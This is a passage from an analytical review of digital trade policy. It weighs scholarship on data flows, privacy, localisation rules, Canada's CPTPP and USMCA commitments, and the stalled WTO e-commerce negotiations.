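Panels rarely try to discover what officials really wanted. They look for signs of a rule's purpose in its design, as in the dispute over American restrictions on online gambling. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the restrictions were necessary to protect public morals, but the United States could not show that it applied them equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races, so it lost on this point. A data storage rule that exempted domestic companies would look suspicious for the same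 reason. This method works less well when a rule applies to everyone and its purposes are all sincere, since Article XIV does not require privacy to be the only reason for a privacy measure.

In *Cybersecurity, National Security and Trade in the Digital Era* (2024), Ciuriak points out that cyberattacks are almost impossible to attribute with certainty and that governments keep the relevant evidence secret. He suggests that disputes over cybersecurity may need diplomacy more than strict legal procedure. That is realistic, but relying on diplomacy deprives a small country of some of the protection that legal rules give it against a stronger one.

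### When privacy, security and competition law collide

Oscar Borgogno and Michele Savini Zangrandi, economists at the Bank of Italy, divide the subject differently. In *Data Governance* (2022), they identify three regulatory "levers": data control, national security and competition policy. Data control includes privacy law and rules that require companies and public bodies to share data.

Their levers are bodies of law, whereas Ciuriak and Ptashkina's pillars are closer to purposes. National security appears in both lists, and competition policy fits mostly under economic value capture. Data control fits under more than one pillar. For example, the right to move personal data to another service gives people more control and may also weaken a dominant platform. The levers help a government see which laws and agencies are involved, but unlike the pillars, they have no obvious place for content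 rules.

Borgogno and Savini Zangrandi find that a change in one area often has unintended effects in another. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking iPhone users. Facebook called this anti-competitive, while others welcomed it as competition over privacy. The French competition authority at first declined to intervene, but in 2025 it fined Apple €150 million for how it had introduced the change. Companies, like governments, can use privacy both to protect people and to disadvantage rivals.

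Competition authorities have also begun to enforce privacy rules. Germany's authority found that Facebook had abused its market power by collecting users' data from other websites in breach of data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that a competition authority may take such breaches into account.

Privacy and security have conflicted most visibly over transfers of data from Europe to the United States. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies had access to data from Facebook, Google and other large platforms. The Austrian activist Max Schrems challenged Facebook's transfers, and in 2015 the European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the agreement that allowed them. In 2020 the court struck down its replacement, Privacy Shield, as commentators had predicted when Ciuriak and Ptashkina were writing. The court found that American surveillance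 was disproportionate and that Europeans could not enforce their rights against US authorities. American critics replied that the court was judging American security practices although it had no power to judge those of EU members. The EU approved a third arrangement in 2023.

Under the framework, the Schrems cases show that one country's security policy can defeat a choice made by another's public. Europeans had chosen strong privacy protection, but it became much less effective once their data reached American companies. Restricting transfers obstructed trade, but it was one of the few remedies the EU could impose by itself.

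### Canada's commitments

Trade agreements can limit such remedies. Patrick Leblond, a professor of public policy at the University of Ottawa, argues that Canada's obligations under the CPTPP and the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) could make future data protection policies ineffective (*Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations*, 2021).

His main concern is that nobody knows how far the exceptions reach. In 2019, for example, Canada's privacy commissioner considered requiring companies to get people's consent before sending their data abroad. Until then, Canadian law had relied on "accountability", under which a company remains responsible for data it passes to others. Geist pointed out that Canada had long described this as adequate protection. A trading partner could therefore argue that the consent rule went further than privacy required.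 The commissioner later dropped the proposal, so no panel considered it.

The USMCA is stricter than the CPTPP in some respects. Its ban on localisation has no exception for public policy objectives. It also omits a CPTPP clause that lets governments require changes to a program's source code, although regulators may still inspect the code in a specific investigation. Another article prevents members from treating social media platforms as if they had written what their users post. Leblond expects this to make it harder for Canada to act against disinformation.

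The USMCA gives Canada more freedom to restrict where data is stored than its localisation article alone would, particularly on security. The treaty has a general security exception, which covers whatever a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and it incorporates the GATS exception for privacy. Leblond therefore overstates the constraint when he writes that the USMCA would require Canada to let companies store data critical to national security in the United States or Mexico.

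Supporters of binding rules answer that uncertainty also hurts companies, which may not invest in a foreign market if its government can cut off their data at any time. Leblond himself cites research by Martina Ferracane and Erik van der Marel, who found that restrictions on data flows reduce trade in digital services. The rules also protect Canadian companies from localisation abroad, which matters to a country too small to retaliate effectively. A privacy law that treats foreign and domestic companies alike, and goes no further than necessary, should survive a challenge.

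This reply is convincing for ordinary privacy laws but less so for new ones, because a government cannot know in advance what a panel will consider necessary. It may abandon a good policy to avoid the risk of a ruling against it. Leblond shows that Canada's freedom to regulate is uncertain, but he does not show that Canada has lost it. He proposes removing data flows from the WTO negotiations and letting a separate body set standards, with data moving freely among the countries that apply them.

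### From regulation to geopolitics

Ciuriak gives security a much larger role in his later work. In *From Gatekeeper to Gameplayer*, a report for IE University in Spain, Ciuriak (2025) calls data both the "new oil" and the "new plutonium", the latter because of its military uses and its power in information warfare. A connected car, for example, is a consumer product that can also record its surroundings, and whoever controls its software might be able to disable it. Ciuriak concludes that connected devices and AI need different trade rules from "inert" products.

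Ciuriak's evidence on information warfare is uneven. He writes that Russia used Facebook data from the consultancy Cambridge Analytica to promote Brexit and the election of Donald Trump, but elsewhere in the same report he calls the evidence of Russian influence circumstantial. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had played no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. Russia did try to influence the 2016 American election, but that does not show that the Facebook data helped it or that its efforts changed the result.

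Ciuriak's economic argument is largely the one he made with Ptashkina, that data creates rents and large countries have an advantage in capturing them. He adds that small open economies may have lost money on data in the 2010s. Between 2000 and 2019, investment in data added to labour productivity in Europe and Canada, but their overall efficiency in using labour and capital fell slightly, while that of the United States rose. He acknowledges that this is not proof, since many other things could explain the difference.

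The report differs most clearly from the joint work in its view of the great powers. In 2018, Ciuriak and Ptashkina thought the EU was best placed to develop workable rules because it could experiment with regulation. Ciuriak now considers the EU weak because generative AI needs cheap energy and capital, and he expects Washington to tolerate European regulation less. The United States was once the main advocate of free data flows, but it withdrew its support for them at the WTO in 2023. Ciuriak's explanation is that China had become a serious competitor.

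That is only part of the explanation, because the US trade representative's office said at the time that it wanted to leave room for domestic debates about regulation. This is a public choice reason. Security became more prominent the following year, when President Biden ordered restrictions on transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and other "countries of concern".

In 2018, Ciuriak and Ptashkina advised small open economies to form a group that would revive discussions at the WTO. Ciuriak now wants them to form a geopolitical coalition strong enough to resist pressure from both Washington and Beijing, perhaps beginning with the EU and the members of the CPTPP. He warns that siding with one power offers little safety. After Canada matched the American tariff of 100 percent on Chinese electric cars, China retaliated against Canadian canola and the United States imposed tariffs on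 Canadian steel and cars. But the coalition would have to reconcile the EU's insistence on deciding its own privacy rules with the CPTPP's requirement that restrictions go no further than necessary.

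## The role of the WTO and other multilateral bodies

Before Ciuriak turned to coalitions, he and Ptashkina looked to the WTO for a settlement, although they doubted it could produce one soon. WTO members had opened a work programme on e-commerce in 1998, but only for discussion, and they needed a consensus to start negotiating. By the end of 2017 the programme had produced only a moratorium, renewed every few years, on customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software and streamed films. Ciuriak and Ptashkina credit the moratorium with helping to preserve "trade peace" through two decades of digital development. Ministers had about eight e-commerce proposals before them in Buenos Aires in December 2017, but a coalition led by India blocked any change.

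### Why agreement looked unlikely

The United States wanted openness, the EU wanted regulation, and China wanted to keep its data to itself. Ciuriak and Ptashkina see "no obvious intersection of interests" among them.

Even the United States and the EU agreed only in general terms. In 2011 they adopted ten principles for trade in communications services, including letting information cross borders and not requiring companies to use local infrastructure. They later diverged on data flows and privacy in their treaties with other countries, and disagreed over companies that shifted profits abroad. The United States preferred to offer these companies incentives to bring their assets home, while the EU wanted to tax what they earned in Europe.

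China was much further from both. Its restrictions had helped produce companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, so an agreement on open data flows would have required China to abandon a policy that was working.

This account treats digital trade in isolation, but governments often accept a rule they dislike in exchange for something else. Vietnam, for example, accepted the TPP's data rules in a treaty that also promised its clothing makers better access to the American market. Negotiations limited to e-commerce offer fewer such exchanges, which supports Ciuriak and Ptashkina's pessimism about the WTO, but governments with conflicting digital interests could still reach a bargain that includes other trade issues.

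### The "Really Good Friends of Digital Trade"

In 2018 Ciuriak and Ptashkina wrote that it might take a digital trade war for countries to find terms they could agree on. They thought countries might reach the same terms sooner and at lower cost by talking, so they urged small open economies to form a group called the "Really Good Friends of Digital Trade". The name comes from the "Really Good Friends of Services", WTO members that had tried to negotiate a separate agreement on services. That group was not an encouraging model, because its talks had stalled at the end of 2016.

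A similar effort on e-commerce was already under way. Burcu Kilic writes in *Digital trade rules*, a 2021 paper published by Germany's Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, that more than 70 countries, led by Australia, Japan and Singapore, signed a joint statement in Buenos Aires. They began negotiating in 2019, and by 2021 the group had 86 members accounting for over 90 percent of world trade.

The group was large enough to write rules for most of the world economy, but its three major powers disagreed. The United States proposed clauses from the USMCA that would let data flow freely and ban local storage requirements. The EU supported both aims but wanted every member to remain free to adopt the privacy safeguards it considered appropriate. China avoided binding commitments on either subject and concentrated on paperless trade, consumer protection and help for poorer countries.

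### Is data ready for treaties?

Ciuriak (2018) argues in *Digital Trade* that governments do not know enough about data to make binding promises about it, partly on the basis of the history of patents. Venice passed a patent law in 1474, but the first major treaty on industrial property, the Paris Convention, dates from 1883. By then governments had seen how patents worked, and for another century they could largely choose which treaties to join. Trade agreements made intellectual property protection compulsory only from the late 1980s. By contrast, governments agreed to treaty clauses on data when most of the domestic law was still unwritten.

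Ciuriak lists some questions that legislators had yet to answer. Who is liable when a machine acting on its own causes harm? When can software enter into a binding contract? If an algorithm leads a bank to refuse someone credit, or a parole board to keep someone in prison, may that person examine the program and the data behind it? A treaty that restricts the disclosure of source code could limit a legislature's options on the last question before it has debated them.

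Ciuriak's economic argument depends on whether data is capital or only helps complete sales, in which case letting it cross borders is convenient for everyone. If data is capital, he argues, a country that promises free data flows gives up its claim to a valuable asset without compensation. He points to Tencent and Alibaba, which each reached a market value of about $500 billion in 2017, partly because China had closed most of its internet sector to foreigners.

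That overstates what a country gives up. A data-flow clause lets companies move data they have lawfully collected, but the government can still tax those companies, and its own companies gain the same freedom abroad. The Chinese example also has limited relevance to Canada, the country Ciuriak was advising. Tencent's messaging service had nearly a billion users, and no policy could have given a Canadian company a home market of that size.

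Ciuriak does not object to international cooperation in general. The International Telecommunication Union sets technical standards, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers manages domain names, and a United Nations commission works on the law of electronic contracts. The OECD and the G20, a forum of large economies, discuss guidelines. In his view, these bodies provide public goods and leave governments free to build up their own industries. He wanted Canada to be cautious about binding trade commitments, but it ratified the CPTPP later in 2018 and the USMCA in 2020.

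Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2019) give developing countries similar advice in *A strategy to leverage the digital transformation for development*. They warn that early commitments could lock in the advantages of large technology companies while the rules are still changing. They recommend that a government first draw up a plan for investment, infrastructure, market regulation and privacy, since thinking the issues through is "almost as important as implementation". However, a government that stays out of the talks may later have to accept or reject rules that others wrote. Kilic reports that many developing countries first resisted e-commerce negotiations and then joined them.

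### From a common framework to a détente

By April 2020 Ciuriak and Ptashkina were looking beyond the question of whether to sign, and were calling for governments to redefine their policy space and reconcile their policies with a multilateral framework "adapted for the digital age". This framework would have to connect the WTO's talks and the G20's initiative on data flows with specialist work on competition, intellectual property and taxation. In the paper's abstract, they describe all of these as efforts under way, without dividing the tasks among them or ranking them.

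A tax dispute shows why the division matters. In 2019 France introduced a tax on large digital companies' revenues, and the United States opened an investigation that could lead to tariffs on French goods. The OECD was meanwhile negotiating common rules for taxing such companies. A working framework would have to specify whether a tax that follows the OECD's rules is safe from trade retaliation. In *Trade Law in a Data Driven Economy*, Gregory Shaffer suggests that a trade agreement could do this by incorporating tax rules written at the OECD or the G20.

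The G20's "Data Free Flow with Trust" initiative, which Japan proposed in 2019, is also hard to turn into obligations. Governments can all endorse "trust" and still disagree about whether it requires a strict privacy law or only that companies keep their promises. IISD sees potential in the initiative's flexibility but thinks that putting it into practice will require much closer cooperation among regulators.

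Two months after the framework appeared, Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2020) gave more attention to the great powers in *The State Also Rises*. They compare data with the main productive assets of earlier periods (land, machinery and intellectual property) and conclude that a data-driven economy needs a much larger role for the state. The state invests, regulates and helps its companies capture rents abroad. This last role makes a treaty harder to negotiate because the governments writing the rules are also competing for those rents. Ciuriak and Ptashkina therefore want a broader revision of multilateral rules and "a new détente" among the main powers.

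The term comes from the Cold War and suggests that rivals can limit their competition without ending it. The aircraft industry, one of Ciuriak and Ptashkina's precedents for digital rivalry, is an example. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to cap direct government support for a new airliner at a third of its development cost. The agreement lasted until 2004, when the United States withdrew and both sides took their complaints to the WTO. A similar truce over data would be harder to monitor. Officials can try to count subsidies, but a government may also support a domestic platform through a privacy rule, a security review or a blocked website, each of which may have a sincere purpose as well.

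### How much should a treaty do?

Shaffer would leave most regulation to national governments, mainly because of uncertainty. If nobody knows which rules for data will work, countries can learn by trying different ones, and a mistake in one system does less damage elsewhere. He compares this with the 2008 financial crisis, when Chinese banks were less exposed to the American mortgage market than Western banks were, so China could keep buying other countries' exports while much of the world was in recession.

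Shaffer still wants a modest WTO agreement. It would cover matters such as electronic signatures, fraud and spam, and would refer to standards from specialist bodies, as the WTO's food safety rules do. Poorer countries would take on obligations as they received technical help, an arrangement he borrows from the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement of 2017. Regulators would report their results to one another and answer questions about them. He would also extend the national security exception to cyber threats that fall short of an emergency.

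However, deference also protects bad rules. A government that requires local storage to favour domestic companies can call the rule an experiment, and questions from foreign regulators will not force it to stop. The comparison with 2008 is more convincing for infrastructure than for law. Telephone networks that use equipment from several suppliers are less likely to fail together, but having fifty different deadlines for reporting a data breach does not make anyone safer.

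Evenett, Fritz and Giardini (2023) argue in *Deterring Digital Trade Without Discrimination* that such differences in regulation can divide a market even if every country treats foreign and domestic companies alike. Suppose ten countries require platforms to remove illegal posts, and each defines illegality differently. A platform that operates in all ten has to follow ten sets of rules, while a local competitor follows one. The British government estimated that the content rules in its proposed online safety law would cost the platforms with the greatest reach and risk 7.5 percent of their turnover. If several countries pass such laws, a company may withdraw from some of those countries, since leaving a market costs a digital business less than closing a factory costs a manufacturer.

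The WTO's rules against discrimination do not help much here because nobody has discriminated. Evenett and colleagues would therefore take some principles from the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers product regulations, and apply them to digital services. Governments would follow international standards where these exist and avoid unreasonable burdens. They could also recognise one another's rules, so that a company approved in one country could operate in another. Evenett and colleagues do not want identical laws, which they consider too ambitious.

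The governments and companies with the most expertise tend to have the most influence over international standards. An early standard could lock in their preferences before other countries know what they need. Ciuriak objects to early treaties for a similar reason. The evidence of lost trade is also limited. Evenett and colleagues describe compliance costs and companies that threatened to leave, but they do not estimate how much trade regulatory differences have prevented. One of their examples is Meta, Facebook's owner, which warned that it might withdraw services from Europe over the rules on data transfers but ultimately stayed.

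Kilic objects to the purpose of the rules. She argues that large technology companies, facing tighter regulation in Brussels and Washington, have used trade negotiations to limit what regulators can do. She finds that most of the proposals in the WTO talks repeat the CPTPP's text with small changes, and that the United States had done the most to shape that text. Her most persuasive example is source code. A regulator who suspects that an algorithm discriminates may need to examine its code, and a treaty that protects the code can hinder this, although exceptions for specific investigations reduce the problem.

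The same rules can help the large companies' smaller rivals. A start-up, unlike Google, cannot afford a data centre in every country that demands one. The consultancy Stratfor's *The Geopolitics of Trade* (2025) concludes that barriers to data flows generally put smaller companies at the greatest disadvantage. Lobbying by large companies for a rule is therefore weak evidence that they alone benefit from it. Kilic also considers rules like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) very unlikely to satisfy the CPTPP's test for restrictions on data transfers. Yet the United Kingdom joined the CPTPP in 2024 with a privacy law based on the GDPR, and the other members did not require it to replace that law. This suggests that the members saw no obvious conflict, though it does not prove that the law would survive a legal challenge.

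### Fragmentation since 2018

Ciuriak and Ptashkina predicted a "drift towards balkanisation" in 2018. They expected the United States and the EU to clash over regulation, and both to clash with China over market access. National rules have since multiplied. Evenett and colleagues cite a count of more than 2,500 policy developments affecting the digital economy between 2020 and 2022, and Stratfor reported in August 2025 that most governments were progressively adopting data localisation rules. These findings show more regulation and more barriers but do not measure how much trade has been lost.

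The transatlantic conflict over privacy and tax developed much as Ciuriak and Ptashkina expected, but the conflict with China was less predictable. They had focused on foreign companies' access to the Chinese market, but the United States also began to exclude Chinese equipment from its networks and restrict transfers of Americans' data to China.

Ciuriak and Ptashkina wrongly thought that progress in regional agreements would probably "peter out" once the CPTPP and RCEP took effect. Instead, governments began to write agreements devoted entirely to digital trade. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed one in June 2020 and left it open to other countries, and Australia and Singapore concluded another. These agreements may divide the world into blocs, since each binds only its own members. But Evenett and colleagues find that the agreements' texts overlap considerably, so the result is less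 chaotic than their number suggests.

The United States dropped its demand for free data flows at the WTO in 2023, which is a more serious problem for the theory. If a lead in digital markets gives a country an interest in openness, the United States should have kept making that demand while its companies were ahead. They were still ahead in 2023, but other concerns had come to outweigh the interests of American exporters. A country's commercial position is therefore a less reliable guide to its trade policy than Ciuriak and Ptashkina assumed.

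The change also affected the negotiations that had begun in 2019. In July 2024 Australia, Japan and Singapore published a text for an agreement on e-commerce, covering subjects such as electronic signatures, spam and consumer protection. It contained no general right to move data across borders and no ban on localisation, and the United States did not support it. The text was closer to Shaffer's modest agreement than to a comprehensive framework for data. Its omissions fit Ciuriak and Ptashkina's view that the major powers had little common ground on data. Adding such an agreement to the WTO's rules requires a consensus of all members, including countries such as India that had stayed out of the talks.

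The WTO's full membership had made even less progress. At their conference in early 2024, ministers called for reviving the 1998 work programme. DiCaprio (2024) takes this as a commitment to advancing digital trade rules, and proposes an agreement with clear guidelines for exchanging data across borders. But the need to revive the programme after 26 years also indicates that it had achieved little.

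The same conference extended the moratorium on customs duties until 31 March 2026 at the latest. Ciuriak and Ptashkina had warned that letting it expire would make a trade war more likely. If it did expire, however, governments would still have to decide to charge duties, and the members of the USMCA, among others, have promised one another not to. Many developing countries dislike the moratorium because they fear losing revenue as downloads replace physical copies of films, books and software. Shaffer points out that they can recover some of it through sales or value-added taxes, provided they tax foreign and domestic sellers alike.
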